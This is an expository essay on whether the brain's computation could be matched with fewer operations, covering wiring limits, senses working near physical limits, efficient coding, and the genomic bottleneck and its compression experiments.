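Training kept the number of connections fixed, so the wiring penalty made connections shorter without removing any. The networks did the task better with the same number of operations, which is a gain in operation efficiency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps by narrowing the range of networks that training has to search. Programmers can get this benefit without physical wires, since the positions and distances exist only in software.

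Brain-like methods don't always make networks with few connections more accurate. *Constrained Hebbian learning supports efficient representational allocation under structural constraints* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) compares standard training with a brain-like rule that strengthens connections between units that are active together. Both methods had the same limits on connections and were tested on three collections of video with sound. In the main comparisons, the brain-like rule kept less information about the input for each bit that was useful for the task, but its accuracy was similar or slightly lower.

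### Extra operations or fewer

Limited wiring could add operations by forcing neurons to pass messages through relays. In *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling*, Changizi (2001) estimates that if one neocortex has a thousand times as much grey matter as another, each of its neurons connects to only a tenth as large a share of the others. Yet he calculates that any neuron can still reach any other through about two connections at most. *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* argues that average paths get longer as brains grow, even with some long-range shortcuts.

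If Changizi's figure refers to single neurons, it is too low for humans. By Lennie's count, a neuron with 17,500 synapses can reach at most about 300 million others in two steps, but the cortex has 19 billion neurons, so most pairs must be at least three synapses apart. Replacing a three-step path with a direct connection would reduce three spike arrivals to one if the neurons in between only passed the message on.

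Few neurons can be relays of this kind, because each one also combines thousands of other inputs. A relay that distributes a message widely also adds almost no work. Sending a spike directly to 10,000 neurons takes 10,000 arrivals, and sending it through one relay that connects to all of them adds only one more.

Slow or scarce connections might also lead two distant areas to repeat a calculation that one could have done for both. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Large brains seem to avoid some of this repetition by specialising. Changizi told Scientific American that large brains group neurons with similar functions into modules, with fewer direct long-distance connections between modules. The two hemispheres also take on different tasks, so less information has to cross between them.

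The limit on wiring removes far more operations than relays could add. If every cortical neuron connected to all the others, each spike would arrive at 19 billion synapses instead of 17,500, and the cortex would have to process about a million times as many arrivals. Carlsmith's estimate counts the synapses that brains have, so it already includes this reduction. An engineer with unlimited wiring would have little reason to add the missing connections. Machines also have wiring limits, since fetching numbers from memory uses much more energy than adding them.

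Even if a third of all spike arrivals served only as relays or repeated work done elsewhere, removing them would cut the computation needed by a factor of only 1.5. Long sequential procedures might save a little more on some tasks. Avoiding the brain's slow signals and limited wiring could plausibly cut the total by a factor between 1 and 2, probably closer to 1.

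## Senses and nerve cells that work near physical limits

The argument that the brain is efficient depends on natural selection having brought it close to the best possible design. Nobody can check this for the whole brain, because nobody knows the minimum number of operations its tasks require. The senses are easier to judge because physics limits how well any device can detect light, sound or chemicals, and researchers have measured how close some living things come to those limits.

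### How few photons people can see

Light comes in indivisible units called photons, so no eye can respond to less than one. In 1942, Selig Hecht, Simon Shlaer and Maurice Pirenne published the classic measurement of how many photons people need to see a flash. After their eyes had adapted to the dark, observers reported whether they saw brief, faint flashes of blue-green light. To see a flash 60% of the time, they needed 54 to 148 photons at the front of the eye. The cornea reflects about 4% of the light, the inside of the eye absorbs half of the rest, and at least 80% of what reaches the retina passes straight through. That left at most 5 to 14 photons to act on the rods, the cells that detect dim light.

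Each flash fell on about 500 rods. If seven photons land at random among them, the chance that any rod gets two is about 4%, so the three researchers concluded that a rod can respond to a single photon. According to *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors*, physiologists first recorded such responses directly in the 1970s, in toad rods.

Hecht and his colleagues also estimated the number of photons without assuming anything about losses in the eye. Identical flashes deliver varying numbers of photons. If the rods absorb a photons on average and the observer needs at least n, the probability of seeing the flash is

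P = 1 − e^(−a) × (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(n−1)/(n−1)!).

Raising the probability of seeing the flash from 10% to 90% would require making it 22 times brighter if one photon were enough, but only three times brighter if the observer needed six. The observers' probability of seeing the flash rose steeply enough with brightness to imply that they needed 5 to 8 photons, which agrees well with the first method.

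Rods also give false signals, so needing several photons to detect a flash isn't necessarily a flaw. Heat sets off a primate rod about 0.006 times per second, so 500 rods produce about three false signals per second, or 0.6 in a fifth of a second. An observer who reported a flash after a single signal would report one in 45% of intervals of that length with no light. Waiting for five signals cuts this to about 1 in 2,500. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* concludes that people and many other species come remarkably close to the limits set by photon statistics and rod noise.

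Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, tested whether people can see a single photon. A crystal produced photons in pairs, and a camera caught one photon of each pair, which showed that the other was heading for the observer's eye. In 30,767 trials, three young men judged which of two intervals contained the light. In the 2,420 trials with exactly one photon, they were right 51.6% of the time, a result that chance alone would produce about one time in 18. When they felt most confident, they were right 60% of the time.

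The score was bound to be low, because the researchers estimated that only about 6% of the photons produced a signal in the retina. An observer who noticed all of those signals and guessed the rest of the time would score 53%. But the men also scored 50.5% in trials where the camera detected no photon, almost all of which were blank, so they did only about one percentage point better with a photon.

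Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues doubt the result in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* (2024). They report running a version of the experiment with more trials, still unpublished, in which people did no better than chance. Physicists in Leiden were testing the question again in 2025, according to Vanderleek's *One photon in a sea of darkness*, published that year.

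Kilpeläinen and colleagues think the eye gives up detecting single photons to do something more useful. They asked five people to detect a flash in darkness and to judge which of two dim flashes was brighter. Detection is the easier task for a device that counts every photon, because the number of photons varies more in brighter flashes. But the five people found detection harder, needing a larger increase in light to notice a flash in darkness than to tell two flashes apart.

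A threshold in the retina would explain this. Suppose a circuit responds only to six or more signals, and false signals usually supply two. A flash in darkness must then add four before the circuit responds. If a first flash already adds four, every extra photon in a brighter flash adds to the response. Recordings from primate retinas fit this account, with a threshold of about two photon signals within a group of some 2,000 rods. The threshold removes much of the rods' noise, but also many real photon signals. On average, the five people came close to the limit set by photon statistics when comparing flashes, but were far from it when detecting them. Comparing brightness is probably the more useful skill, since according to Vanderleek about a million photons enter the eye each second even on a moonless night.

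### Hearing against thermal noise

The ear has to detect movements smaller than those that heat causes in its own cells. Bergevin, Freeman and Coffin (2025), in *How Exceptional Is the Ear?*, calculate that the faintest audible sound delivers about 10^-17 joules to the eardrum in a fifth of a second. That is roughly 2,000 times the thermal energy kT, and somewhat less than the energy that the faintest visible flash delivers to the eye. The sound moves the eardrum by about a picometre, a hundredth of the diameter of a hydrogen atom.

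Hair cells in the inner ear turn this movement into electrical signals. Each has a bundle of tiny rods on top, and bending the bundle opens channels in the cell. The bundle behaves like a spring, which heat keeps in motion by an average of

x = √(kT/κ),

where κ is its stiffness. For a stiffness of 10^-3 newtons per metre, this comes to about 2 nanometres. Experiments on frogs and turtles give 3 to 4. Yet the faintest audible sound moves the membrane under a mammal's hair cells by only about 0.1 nanometres, so the noise looks 30 or 40 times larger than the signal.

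An ear could still hear such a sound by averaging, as a pool of noisy neurons does. Reducing 3 nanometres of noise to 0.1 would take about 900 independent readings, which many cells might supply in a fraction of a second. Bergevin and colleagues therefore call it "unclear" whether the ear detects signals below the thermal noise. Nobody has measured how much the bundles jitter in a living mammal, and the experiments on frogs and turtles removed the structures that normally lie over them.

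The ear also uses energy to amplify sounds, but this may not help it detect the faintest ones. In *Physical Limits to Auditory Transduction of Hair-Cell Bundles*, Song, Lee and Ahn (2015) built an artificial hair-cell bundle with active feedback. The feedback strengthened its response but also heated it, and the smallest force it could detect stayed the same.

The balance organs use hair cells similar to those used for hearing. *Noise and vestibular perception of passive self-motion* reports that the weakest movement people can feel supplies each of these cells with about as much energy as thermal motion does. So hair cells probably work within a factor of ten or so of thermal noise, but how close the whole ear comes to the best possible performance is unknown. The ear's sensitivity does not reach the limit set by the quantum uncertainty principle, although the physicist William Bialek once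 claimed that it did.

### How well bacteria count molecules

In 1977, the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell worked out how accurately a cell can measure the concentration of a chemical around it. Picture the cell as a sphere of width a that counts the molecules inside it. At concentration c, it contains about n = ca³ of them. Molecules drift in and out at random, so the count fluctuates by √n, a relative error of 1/√n. Fresh molecules replace the old ones after about a²/D seconds, where D measures how fast they diffuse. In a time T, the cell can therefore make about DT/a² independent counts, and averaging them reduces the relative error to

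1 / √(ca³ × DT/a²) = 1 / √(DacT).

Physicists still disagree about the exact limit even for a single receptor, as *Know the single-receptor sensing limit?* (2015) explains, but they accept its general form. *Functional and evolutionary aspects of chemoreceptors* applies the formula to a cell with a radius of one micrometre and a small molecule at a micromolar concentration. The cell needs about 17 milliseconds to measure the concentration to within 1%. The bacterium *E. coli* can detect some amino acids at a thousandth of that concentration, where the same precision would take 17 seconds. In one second, it could at best measure this lower concentration to within about 4%.

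*E. coli* finds food by comparing chemical concentrations as it swims. If the concentration is rising, it swims for longer before turning. Berg and Purcell calculated a physical limit on how precisely a cell can measure concentration, and found that *E. coli* could detect enough molecules to make this comparison. *Sense and sensitivity* (2015) still described its behaviour as consistent with that limit.

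That shows only that the task is possible. Henry Mattingly and colleagues directly compared the cells' performance with the physical limit in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024). They used a fluorescent signal to follow the enzyme that relays signals from a cell's receptors towards its motors, and calculated how much information its activity holds about changes in concentration. They compared this with the information in the arriving molecules, which sets the physical limit. The cells kept far less than the limit allows, so something inside them, and not the random arrival of molecules, limits how well they navigate. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026), a commentary on the work, calls the result surprising.

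Mattingly and colleagues suggest several reasons why *E. coli* falls short of the limit. It packs receptors for different chemicals into one array, which weakens its response to any one of them. More precise signalling may also use too much energy or interfere with another task, such as staying put once the cell has found a peak in concentration. If some mutants came closer to the limit, it would show that the cell's machinery allows better sensing and that energy use or competing needs hold it back. Other bacteria may do better, since an earlier analysis put a marine species, *Vibrio ordalii*, within a factor of about six of the limit.

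### The facets of an insect's eye

An insect's compound eye is a dome of many small lenses, or facets, each pointing in a slightly different direction. Small facets can sample more directions, but light spreads out as it passes through a narrow opening, an effect called diffraction. On a dome of radius R, neighbouring facets of width d point d/R radians apart. Diffraction blurs each facet's view by about λ/d, where λ is the wavelength. The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

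d = √(λR).

The physicist Richard Feynman used the bee as an example in his undergraduate lectures. For an eye with a radius of 3 millimetres and light with a wavelength of 0.4 micrometres, the best facet width is about 35 micrometres. Real bee facets are about 30 micrometres wide, which by this formula makes the combined blur only 1% worse than the minimum. But the blur would be only 15% worse than the minimum with facets of 20 micrometres, so the match is less impressive than it looks.

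Selection tuned the facets of the compound eye almost perfectly but did not replace the overall design, which is poor at seeing detail. By the same formula, a compound eye that matched the sharpest part of human vision in every direction would need to be about 12 metres across. A human eye uses a single lens and is about 2.4 centimetres across, although it sees sharply only in the centre.

### Efficient coding and the thinnest axons

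Efficient coding is the hypothesis that nerve cells are arranged to carry the most information about natural signals for the resources they use. In its simplest form, it predicts the shape of a neuron's response curve. Suppose that, because of noise, other cells can distinguish only four levels of a neuron's response. If the neuron uses all four equally often, each response conveys 2 bits. If it uses one level 70% of the time and the others 10% each, each response conveys an average of 1.36 bits. To use its levels equally, the neuron's response should change steeply across common stimuli and hardly at all across rare ones. If the neuron signals contrast, its response to a given contrast should be proportional to the share of natural contrasts that are weaker.

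In 1981, Simon Laughlin tested this on cells that receive signals from a fly's photoreceptors. He measured contrasts in natural scenes and calculated the shape of the ideal curve from these alone. Then he recorded how the cells responded to sudden changes in brightness. Their response curve closely matched the ideal one.

Other neurons in flies adjust their response curves as conditions change. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* (Koren and Panzeri, 2026) describes one called H1, which spreads its responses over a wider range when its input varies more and a narrower one when its input varies less.

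Some axons also seem to have reached a physical limit on how thin they can be. Thinner axons would take up less space and use less energy, but noise from ion channels opening at random would affect them more. Castelvecchi explains in *Faster, Smaller, Better* that when a channel opens at random in a thick axon, it closes again before it lets in many ions. In a very thin axon, it can start a false spike. The voltage that a given current produces in a long axon is proportional to d^(−3/2), where d is the axon's diameter, so going from 1 micrometre to 0.1 makes the effect of one channel about 32 times larger.

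Aldo Faisal, John White and Laughlin simulated thin axons in 2005. In axons less than about 0.1 micrometres across, false spikes were so frequent that the axon was useless, and changing the properties of the channels or membrane moved this limit very little. The necessary molecules could fit into an axon 0.06 micrometres across, but the thinnest spiking axons anatomists have found measure 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. The limit applies to wires made with ion channels, not to chips. Many axons in the cortex are several times thicker than the minimum because thicker axons carry spikes faster.

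### Optimal by what measure

A neuron can be optimal only for a particular goal. Researchers express the goal as a cost function, a formula that adds up the quantities the system should keep small, such as errors or energy use. Laughlin's curve is ideal for a cell that must convey as much information as possible with a fixed range of responses. If energy use also counts, the best curve shifts towards lower firing rates.

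Koren and Panzeri simulated one set of networks optimised only to track a signal accurately, and another optimised to track it accurately with few spikes, to save energy. Both tracked the signal about equally well, but the energy-saving networks had stronger inhibition and more internal noise. Their spike counts varied about as much as those of real cortical neurons, while the other networks' counts varied much less.

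Real cortical neurons also share fluctuations that reduce the information they carry together. But in mice making perceptual decisions, these correlated fluctuations were stronger when the animals chose correctly. Koren and Panzeri suggest that spikes arriving together are more likely to make the next neuron fire, so a code that holds less information may pass on more of it. The neurons could then be close to optimal if the measure of optimality includes transmission.

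This may be right, but it makes optimality harder to disprove. If researchers add a new cost whenever neurons fall short of the old ideal, they can make almost any circuit look optimal. Laughlin's test was stronger because he calculated the curve before comparing it with the cell. The bacterial result is also convincing because Mattingly and colleagues used a limit from physics that they couldn't adjust to fit the cells.

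### From the parts to the whole brain

The best evidence that the brain itself works near physical limits comes from tasks in which people compare flashes of light. When people come close to the photon limit, very little information can have been lost between the rods and the decision, a path that runs through the retina, the thalamus and several areas of cortex. At least for this task, evolution built a long series of noisy parts that together lose almost none of the signal. It's reasonable to expect that it also did well on other tasks that mattered as much for as long.

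How well a chain performs depends on the task and the person. Rods respond to one photon, and trained observers need perhaps 5 to 14 to see a flash. But in *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye*, volunteers needed an average of 65 (range 17 to 244) after a similar correction for losses in the eye. The differences between people probably arise partly in the brain, where processing seems to lose much of what the rods detect.

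Photon detection is also unusually easy for selection to improve. The ideal is simple and never changes, and each small improvement helps an animal see slightly better at dusk. No one can write down such an ideal for planning or learning. The best way to plan depends on what the animal knows and what its rivals do, and a better method might require many changes at once, none of which helps alone. Even on a simple task, *E. coli* fell far short of the ideal, though it has faced that task for far more generations than any animal with a cortex.

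Researchers have begun to extend the approach to harder tasks. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis* applies it to judging depth in natural scenes. It finds that the variability of the scenes limits people's performance, and that different people seem to process the scenes in very similar ways. But judging depth is still a perceptual task, with a correct answer that experimenters can calculate.

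Even sensing that reached the physical limits exactly would not determine the number of operations involved, just as the thermodynamic limits do not. The limits on sensing concern how much of a signal survives, not how much computation goes into preserving it.

### Evolved and engineered devices

One can also judge evolution's work by comparing it with what engineers have built for similar purposes. Christiano has compared the two for flight, vision, photosynthesis and energy storage, and Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, drew on his comparisons in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines. The result depends heavily on what one measures, as some approximate figures show.

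| Measure | Evolved | Engineered |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incoming photons that the device detects | 10% in the human eye | Over 90% in the best scientific cameras |
| Share of sunlight turned into usable energy | 1% in typical crops | Over 20% in solar panels |
| Energy stored per kilogram | 38 megajoules in body fat | Under 1 megajoule in a lithium-ion battery, 46 in petrol |
| Long flight without refuelling | 11,700 kilometres at 60 km/h, starting with about half its weight in fat (bar-tailed godwit) | 14,000 kilometres at 900 km/h, starting with about 40% of its weight in fuel (large airliner) |

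A godwit (a wading bird) and an airliner use similar amounts of energy to carry a kilogram over a kilometre. The airliner is 15 times faster and carries hundreds of people, but the godwit can land on a mudflat, feed on worms and reproduce. Solar panels are better than crops at capturing energy, but crops grow from seed and store the energy they capture.

Photosynthesis shows that a process can be inefficient overall even when its first step is nearly perfect. In good conditions, nearly every photon that a leaf's pigments absorb moves an electron. Yet a crop stores only about 1% of the energy in sunlight, because its pigments can't use many of the wavelengths, later chemical steps lose energy, and the plant uses some energy to stay alive.

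Cotra guessed that a machine with roughly the algorithms of 2020 would need about 10^16 FLOP/s to match the brain, ten times Carlsmith's central figure. Cotra added the factor of ten because she judged that engineers' early designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. But solar panels and cameras already outperform their natural counterparts on some measures, while batteries do much worse on another, so the factor could be much too high or much too low.

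The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2021 essay about birds, brains and planes that the brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence that a useful substitute will be hard to build. Evolution tends to produce complex, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would serve people nearly as well. A bird's wing flaps, folds, senses the air and repairs itself, but the first aeroplanes flew without any of these abilities. They needed a way to steer and an engine with enough power for its weight, and they could use far more energy than a bird can get from food.

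This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks engineers must match evolution's efficiency before their machines are useful. It is less helpful for estimating how many operations such a machine would need. An inefficient substitute may well need more computing power than the brain, and Kokotajlo argues that its builders can afford it.

Cannell thinks evolution has come close to physical limits on so many measures that we should expect the brain's algorithms to be near their limit too, even though nobody can yet calculate it. In an exchange with Kokotajlo, he also pointed out that efficiency matters commercially, because a machine has to compete with human workers. The two agreed that a machine could use a thousand times the brain's energy and still be economic, but not a billion times.

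Cannell's pattern is weaker than it looks from a list of successes, because biologists notice and repeat the cases that come close to a limit. For decades they counted *E. coli* as one of these cases without measuring how close it comes. Several of the successes, such as the facets of a compound eye, are also optimal only within an inherited design. If the brains of mice and people are both near the limits for their materials, that kind of efficiency can't explain why people can do so much more.

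Enough senses and nerve cells work near physical limits to make large savings in computation less likely in the early stages of vision and hearing, where natural selection had clear targets and a very long time. Expecting a machine to process the retina's signals as well as the brain does, with a hundredth of the operations, would require a specific reason, such as a faster algorithm or a proven redundancy. The same evidence barely changes the likelihood of large savings in planning and learning.

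## A genome too small to specify the wiring

Natural selection can improve a brain only by changing the DNA that builds it, and human DNA holds far too little information to list the brain's connections. Some people conclude that the brain's learning procedure must be simple enough for engineers to rediscover, while others think DNA holds a compressed form of knowledge that evolution took very long to acquire. Brains might repeat general-purpose circuits because the genome has no room for custom ones. If so, a machine with custom circuits might need fewer operations than the brain does.

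### The size of the gap

DNA is a chain of base pairs. Each base pair can take one of four forms, so it holds 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 of them, which gives

3 × 10^9 × 2 = 6 × 10^9 bits,

or roughly the content of an old compact disc, as *Lost in translation* puts it. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, worked out how much a full list of connections would need. Picking one neuron out of 10^11 takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. Naming the target of each of 10^14 connections therefore takes

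10^14 × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10^15 bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The list could be a little shorter, because the order of a neuron's targets doesn't matter. If each neuron has 1,000 targets, ignoring their order saves about 8.5 bits per connection. Recording the strength of each connection would add a few bits back.

A small animal's genome has room to specify its wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table with one bit for every possible connection between them needs about 90,000 bits. Its genome holds about 200 million bits. The human genome is only some 30 times as large as the worm's, but the human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons.

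The true gap depends on how much of our DNA is both functional and relevant to the brain. According to *Lost in translation*, it is implausible that all of it is. If only a tenth were, the gap would grow to a factor of six million. The gap also depends on how regular the wiring is. If every neuron connected only to cells among its 10,000 nearest neighbours, specifying a target would take 13 bits instead of 37. If it didn't matter which of those neighbours a neuron connected to, the genome wouldn't need to specify individual targets.

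The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so Zador suggests that the small human genome may be "a feature rather than a bug". But a genome 40 times larger than ours would still be about 15,000 times too small for the list. Copying errors would also ruin a genome long enough to hold it. People pass on roughly one new error for every 100 million base pairs, so a list of nearly 2 × 10^15 base pairs would gain almost 20 million errors in each generation.

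### Rules in place of a list

A genome can store rules for making connections instead of a list of them. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. More useful rules depend on cell types. Suppose a brain has 1,000 types of neuron, and its genome sets the probability that nearby cells of any two types will connect. At 8 bits each, the million probabilities would fill about a thousandth of the human genome, however many neurons the brain has.

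Molecular labels allow more precise connections. Neurons carry different proteins on their surfaces, and a growing axon can use them to find suitable partners. In principle, 37 labels, each present or absent, would give every neuron in the brain its own combination. Gradients, steady changes in a chemical's concentration across a tissue, can guide an axon by position. With two gradients at right angles, a million axons from the eye could arrive in the right order without a separate address for each.

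Repetition saves even more. A column of cortex with 10,000 neurons, each making 1,000 connections within the column, has 10 million connections. Listing them at 13 bits each would take 130 million bits, about 2% of the genome. An instruction to make two million copies of the column, enough for the whole cortex, would add about 21 bits. Neuroscientists have long speculated that the neocortex consists of many copies of a basic circuit.

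A spider can build a web without being taught, and a rat raised in a laboratory fears the smell of a fox. Repeated circuits alone don't explain such behaviour, which needs particular connections between particular groups of cells. The genome must somehow hold rules for those connections too.

### Zador's case for innate behaviour

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the genomic bottleneck. He argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome, and that comparatively little comes from clever learning. Artificial networks usually start with random weights and need huge numbers of examples. One system for answering questions about pictures learned from more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year to get as many.

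Children might learn mostly from seeing things without labels, but many animals have little time to learn at all. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Selection favours such abilities because a newborn that functions well is more likely to survive than one that needs a month of practice.

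On this view, experience fills in a structure that the genome provides. When rat pups first leave the nest, cells in the hippocampus immediately begin to map the pups' surroundings, but the map's contents depend on where the pups are. Zador writes in lecture slides that "animal learning is no better than machine learning." Training an artificial network has to replace both evolution and individual learning, so he thinks comparing that training with an animal's learning alone is misleading.

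Zador's evidence is strongest for insects and newborns. He grants that people spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Innate burrowing in mice is weak evidence about how an adult comes to know algebra. The genomic bottleneck also limits how much can be innate. If each of 10^14 synapses holds even one bit, an adult brain can hold over 15,000 times as much information as the genome. Any of that information that the genome's rules don't determine must come from experience or chance.

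### A small network that generates a large one

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024), which Zador co-wrote, tested whether a short description could produce a network that works without training. It used two artificial networks. The p-network does the task, and the much smaller g-network represents the genome. Every neuron in the p-network has a label made of 0s and 1s. Given the labels of two neurons, the g-network outputs the weight of the connection between them.

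The method goes as follows:

1. Give the p-network random weights and train it briefly on the task.
2. Train the g-network to predict those weights from the neurons' labels.
3. Replace all the p-network's weights with the g-network's predictions.
4. Train the p-network briefly again, and return to step 2.

The g-network is too small to memorise the weights, so it can reproduce only the patterns in them. Training the p-network again repairs some of the damage, and over many rounds its weights come to do the task while following a pattern the g-network can express. Formally, the aim is to minimise

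J = E₀ + γH,

where E₀ is the p-network's error before it has any training of its own, H is the size of the g-network and γ sets how much size counts. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues chose a size and minimised the error.

For handwritten digits, the p-network had 636,010 weights and other adjustable numbers, while one of the g-networks had 1,973. Training ran for 500 rounds of 10,000 images each. Random guessing would score 10% on either task in the table.

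| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the video game BeamRider, a p-network generated by a g-network about 3,500 times smaller played almost as well, without any training of its own, as a trained p-network. These factors are large but still far below 600,000.

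The compressed networks started better but didn't learn faster. On the photographs, their accuracy rose along the same curve as a random-weight network's, starting from a later point. Other encodings may do better. Tonelli and Mouret (2013), in *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities*, compared a direct list of connections with two sets of developmental rules on a simple learning task, and their results suggest that developmental rules could help evolved networks learn.

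Whether a g-network helped with a new task depended on what it had been trained on. One trained on digits made learning to recognise clothes somewhat slower than starting from random weights. One trained on the photographs cut training on pictures of house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the original weights worked just as well, but required 92 times as many numbers. The benefit came from the early layers, which respond to simple features. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning.

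This shows that short descriptions of useful networks exist, but not that evolution could find them the same way. The g-network learns directly from the trained weights, but what an animal learns isn't written into the DNA it passes on.

### Compression as a guard against overfitting

Zador argues that a small genome may help an animal by acting as a regulariser, which is anything that pushes a learner towards simpler solutions. The mathematics gives him some support. A description of b bits can specify at most 2^b different networks. The fewer there are to choose from, the less likely it is that one of them fits the training examples by luck. With n independent examples, one can be 99% confident that the error rate on new examples is higher than on the training examples by at most

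√( (b ln 2 + ln 100) / 2n ).

At 8 bits per number, the g-network for digits takes about 16,000 bits. With 60,000 training images, the limit is 0.30, or 30 percentage points. For the full p-network, the formula gives 5.4, which guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1. Yet an ordinary trained p-network gets 98% of new digits right, so a network can avoid overfitting without having a short description.

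*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that do research. One agent develops a strategy using feedback from a set of test data. A second agent that has never seen the data then has to reproduce the strategy from only a short message describing it. The message is too short to carry many accidental details of the test data.

Evidence is mixed on whether neural networks do better on new data when they compress their input. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) measured how much information each layer keeps about the input. Keeping less information was associated with higher accuracy on new data for some combinations of network and task, and with lower accuracy for others.

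The best evidence that compression helped in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated animal that earns points for moving forward. Networks trained from random weights often learned to tumble or slide along on their backs. Networks that got their starting weights from a g-network ran normally from the first attempt, even though the g-network was only 4.9 times smaller than the network it generated. They also adapted faster to a 50% increase in gravity than networks that started with uncompressed trained weights. But the learning curves came from only four training runs per method, and results from one simulated animal aren't enough to establish that small genomes generally produce better brains.

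### Copied modules with generated links

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to networks that keep information in memory. The networks received a stream of 0s and 1s. One task was to report whether the last n digits contained an odd number of 1s, for every n from 2 up to some maximum N. Another was to compare the latest digit with earlier ones.

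The researchers trained a module of 20 to 80 neurons to solve the task for n = 2. They then added a copy of the module for n = 3, another for n = 4, and so on, moving on whenever accuracy passed 98%. Every copy kept the same internal wiring. The links between modules had to differ, because earlier work had shown that copying them didn't work. The researchers either trained these links directly or used a g-network to generate them.

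With modules of 80 neurons, each link has 80 × 80 = 6,400 weights. Reaching n = 40 takes 38 links, or about 243,000 weights. A g-network of the kind they used needs roughly 3,000 numbers, and that count barely grows as modules are added. The g-network's advantage was smaller with smaller modules.

The generated links were also much more alike, with correlations between the links of different modules averaging 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for directly trained links. Random disturbances to the weights reduced accuracy less in generated networks than in directly trained ones when modules had fewer than 60 neurons. That comparison is hard to interpret because the disturbances were the same size for both methods, but the weights were not.

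Depending on their random starting values, some g-networks made no progress for a long time before they began to solve the tasks. Directly trained networks were much less sensitive to their starting values. So even in this simple case, the shorter description could be harder to find.

### Whether people could rediscover the learning procedure

*Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to Michael Nielsen's online textbook on neural networks, makes the optimistic case. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, which hold 250 million bits. If half of these bits concern the brain, that half holds about as much information as 25 million words of English, or 30 Bibles. A large team could study that much text. Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in this difference, but he admits that they may lie in what the two species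 share.

He also cites a 2000 experiment in which Mriganka Sur's team redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex. A rough version of the visual cortex's map of orientations developed there, and simple tests suggested that the ferrets could use it to see. This suggests that different parts of the cortex learn in similar ways. People can also learn rocket engineering, which none of their distant ancestors practised, so at least some of the brain's learning must be quite general.

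The computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued instead that intelligence comes from the diversity of the brain's hundreds of regions, which differ in structure, and not from one principle. Nielsen replies that common principles might produce the different regions, but he doesn't expect anyone to write an intelligent program in under a thousand lines.

The size of the genome doesn't show how complicated the brain's learning program is. Six billion bits, or 750 megabytes, could hold a very complicated program, and nobody knows what share of it specifies learning. The count also leaves out physical processes that the genome doesn't have to encode. A protein folds into shape by itself, but a computer needs a long program to predict that shape.

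A short program can still be hard to discover. A 256-bit encryption key fits on one line, but finding it by trial and error could take 2^256, or about 10^77, guesses. Azerbayev (2022) separates a program's length from the difficulty of discovering it, and uses the term "legibility hypothesis" for the claim that people could work out the algorithm for general intelligence that the genome contains. Someone who rejects this hypothesis can still expect to build intelligent machines by training ever larger networks. The size of the genome makes the hypothesis more plausible than the number of synapses would suggest, but it does not show how long finding the algorithm would take.

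### Compact rules as stored knowledge

The abstract of a 2004 NASA talk, *What is Thought?*, summarises the computer scientist Eric Baum's proposal that the mind is an evolved program that exploits the compact structure of the world. In a review of Baum's work, Palermo (2020) explains that such a program could be both short and valuable because evolution performed vastly more computation than the genome could record, leaving a highly compressed result. Palermo thinks the program is so general because it is compact relative to the computation that produced it.

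The g-networks support part of this. The 1,973 numbers for digits came from 500 rounds of training on 10,000 images each, and a new p-network benefits from that training without seeing any of the images. But the same g-network was no help with clothes, although it was very compact and took a lot of computation to find. How widely a compact description applies depends on the tasks that shaped it. If the human genome holds general knowledge, that is probably because our ancestors faced many different problems.

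Even very valuable knowledge in the genome would mainly affect how much training a machine needs, not the number of operations per second it needs afterwards. Machines can also avoid this bottleneck, because an engineer can copy everything a trained network has learned into its successor, whereas a child has to start again from the genome. A full list of the connections in a human brain would take about 460 terabytes, which fits on a few dozen large hard drives.

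### Generic circuits and the number of operations

A short description doesn't by itself change how much computation a network needs to run. The p-network for digits performs about 635,000 multiplications per image, whether its weights come from a g-network or from ordinary training. Generating the weights takes about 900 multiplications per weight but is done only once, so it adds as much work as recognising about 900 images.

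Lifting the bottleneck would save operations only if custom wiring could do the same work with fewer connections. In the digit network, generated weights reached 94% accuracy, while freely trained weights reached 98% with the same number of connections. A network generated from such a short description might need more connections to reach 98% without training.

But experience strengthens some synapses and removes others, so a circuit that begins as a copy can end up specialised. The genome therefore limits how specific a newborn's wiring can be much more than it limits an adult's. Experience probably can't do much to change the overall plan, such as which types of neuron exist and which areas they reach.

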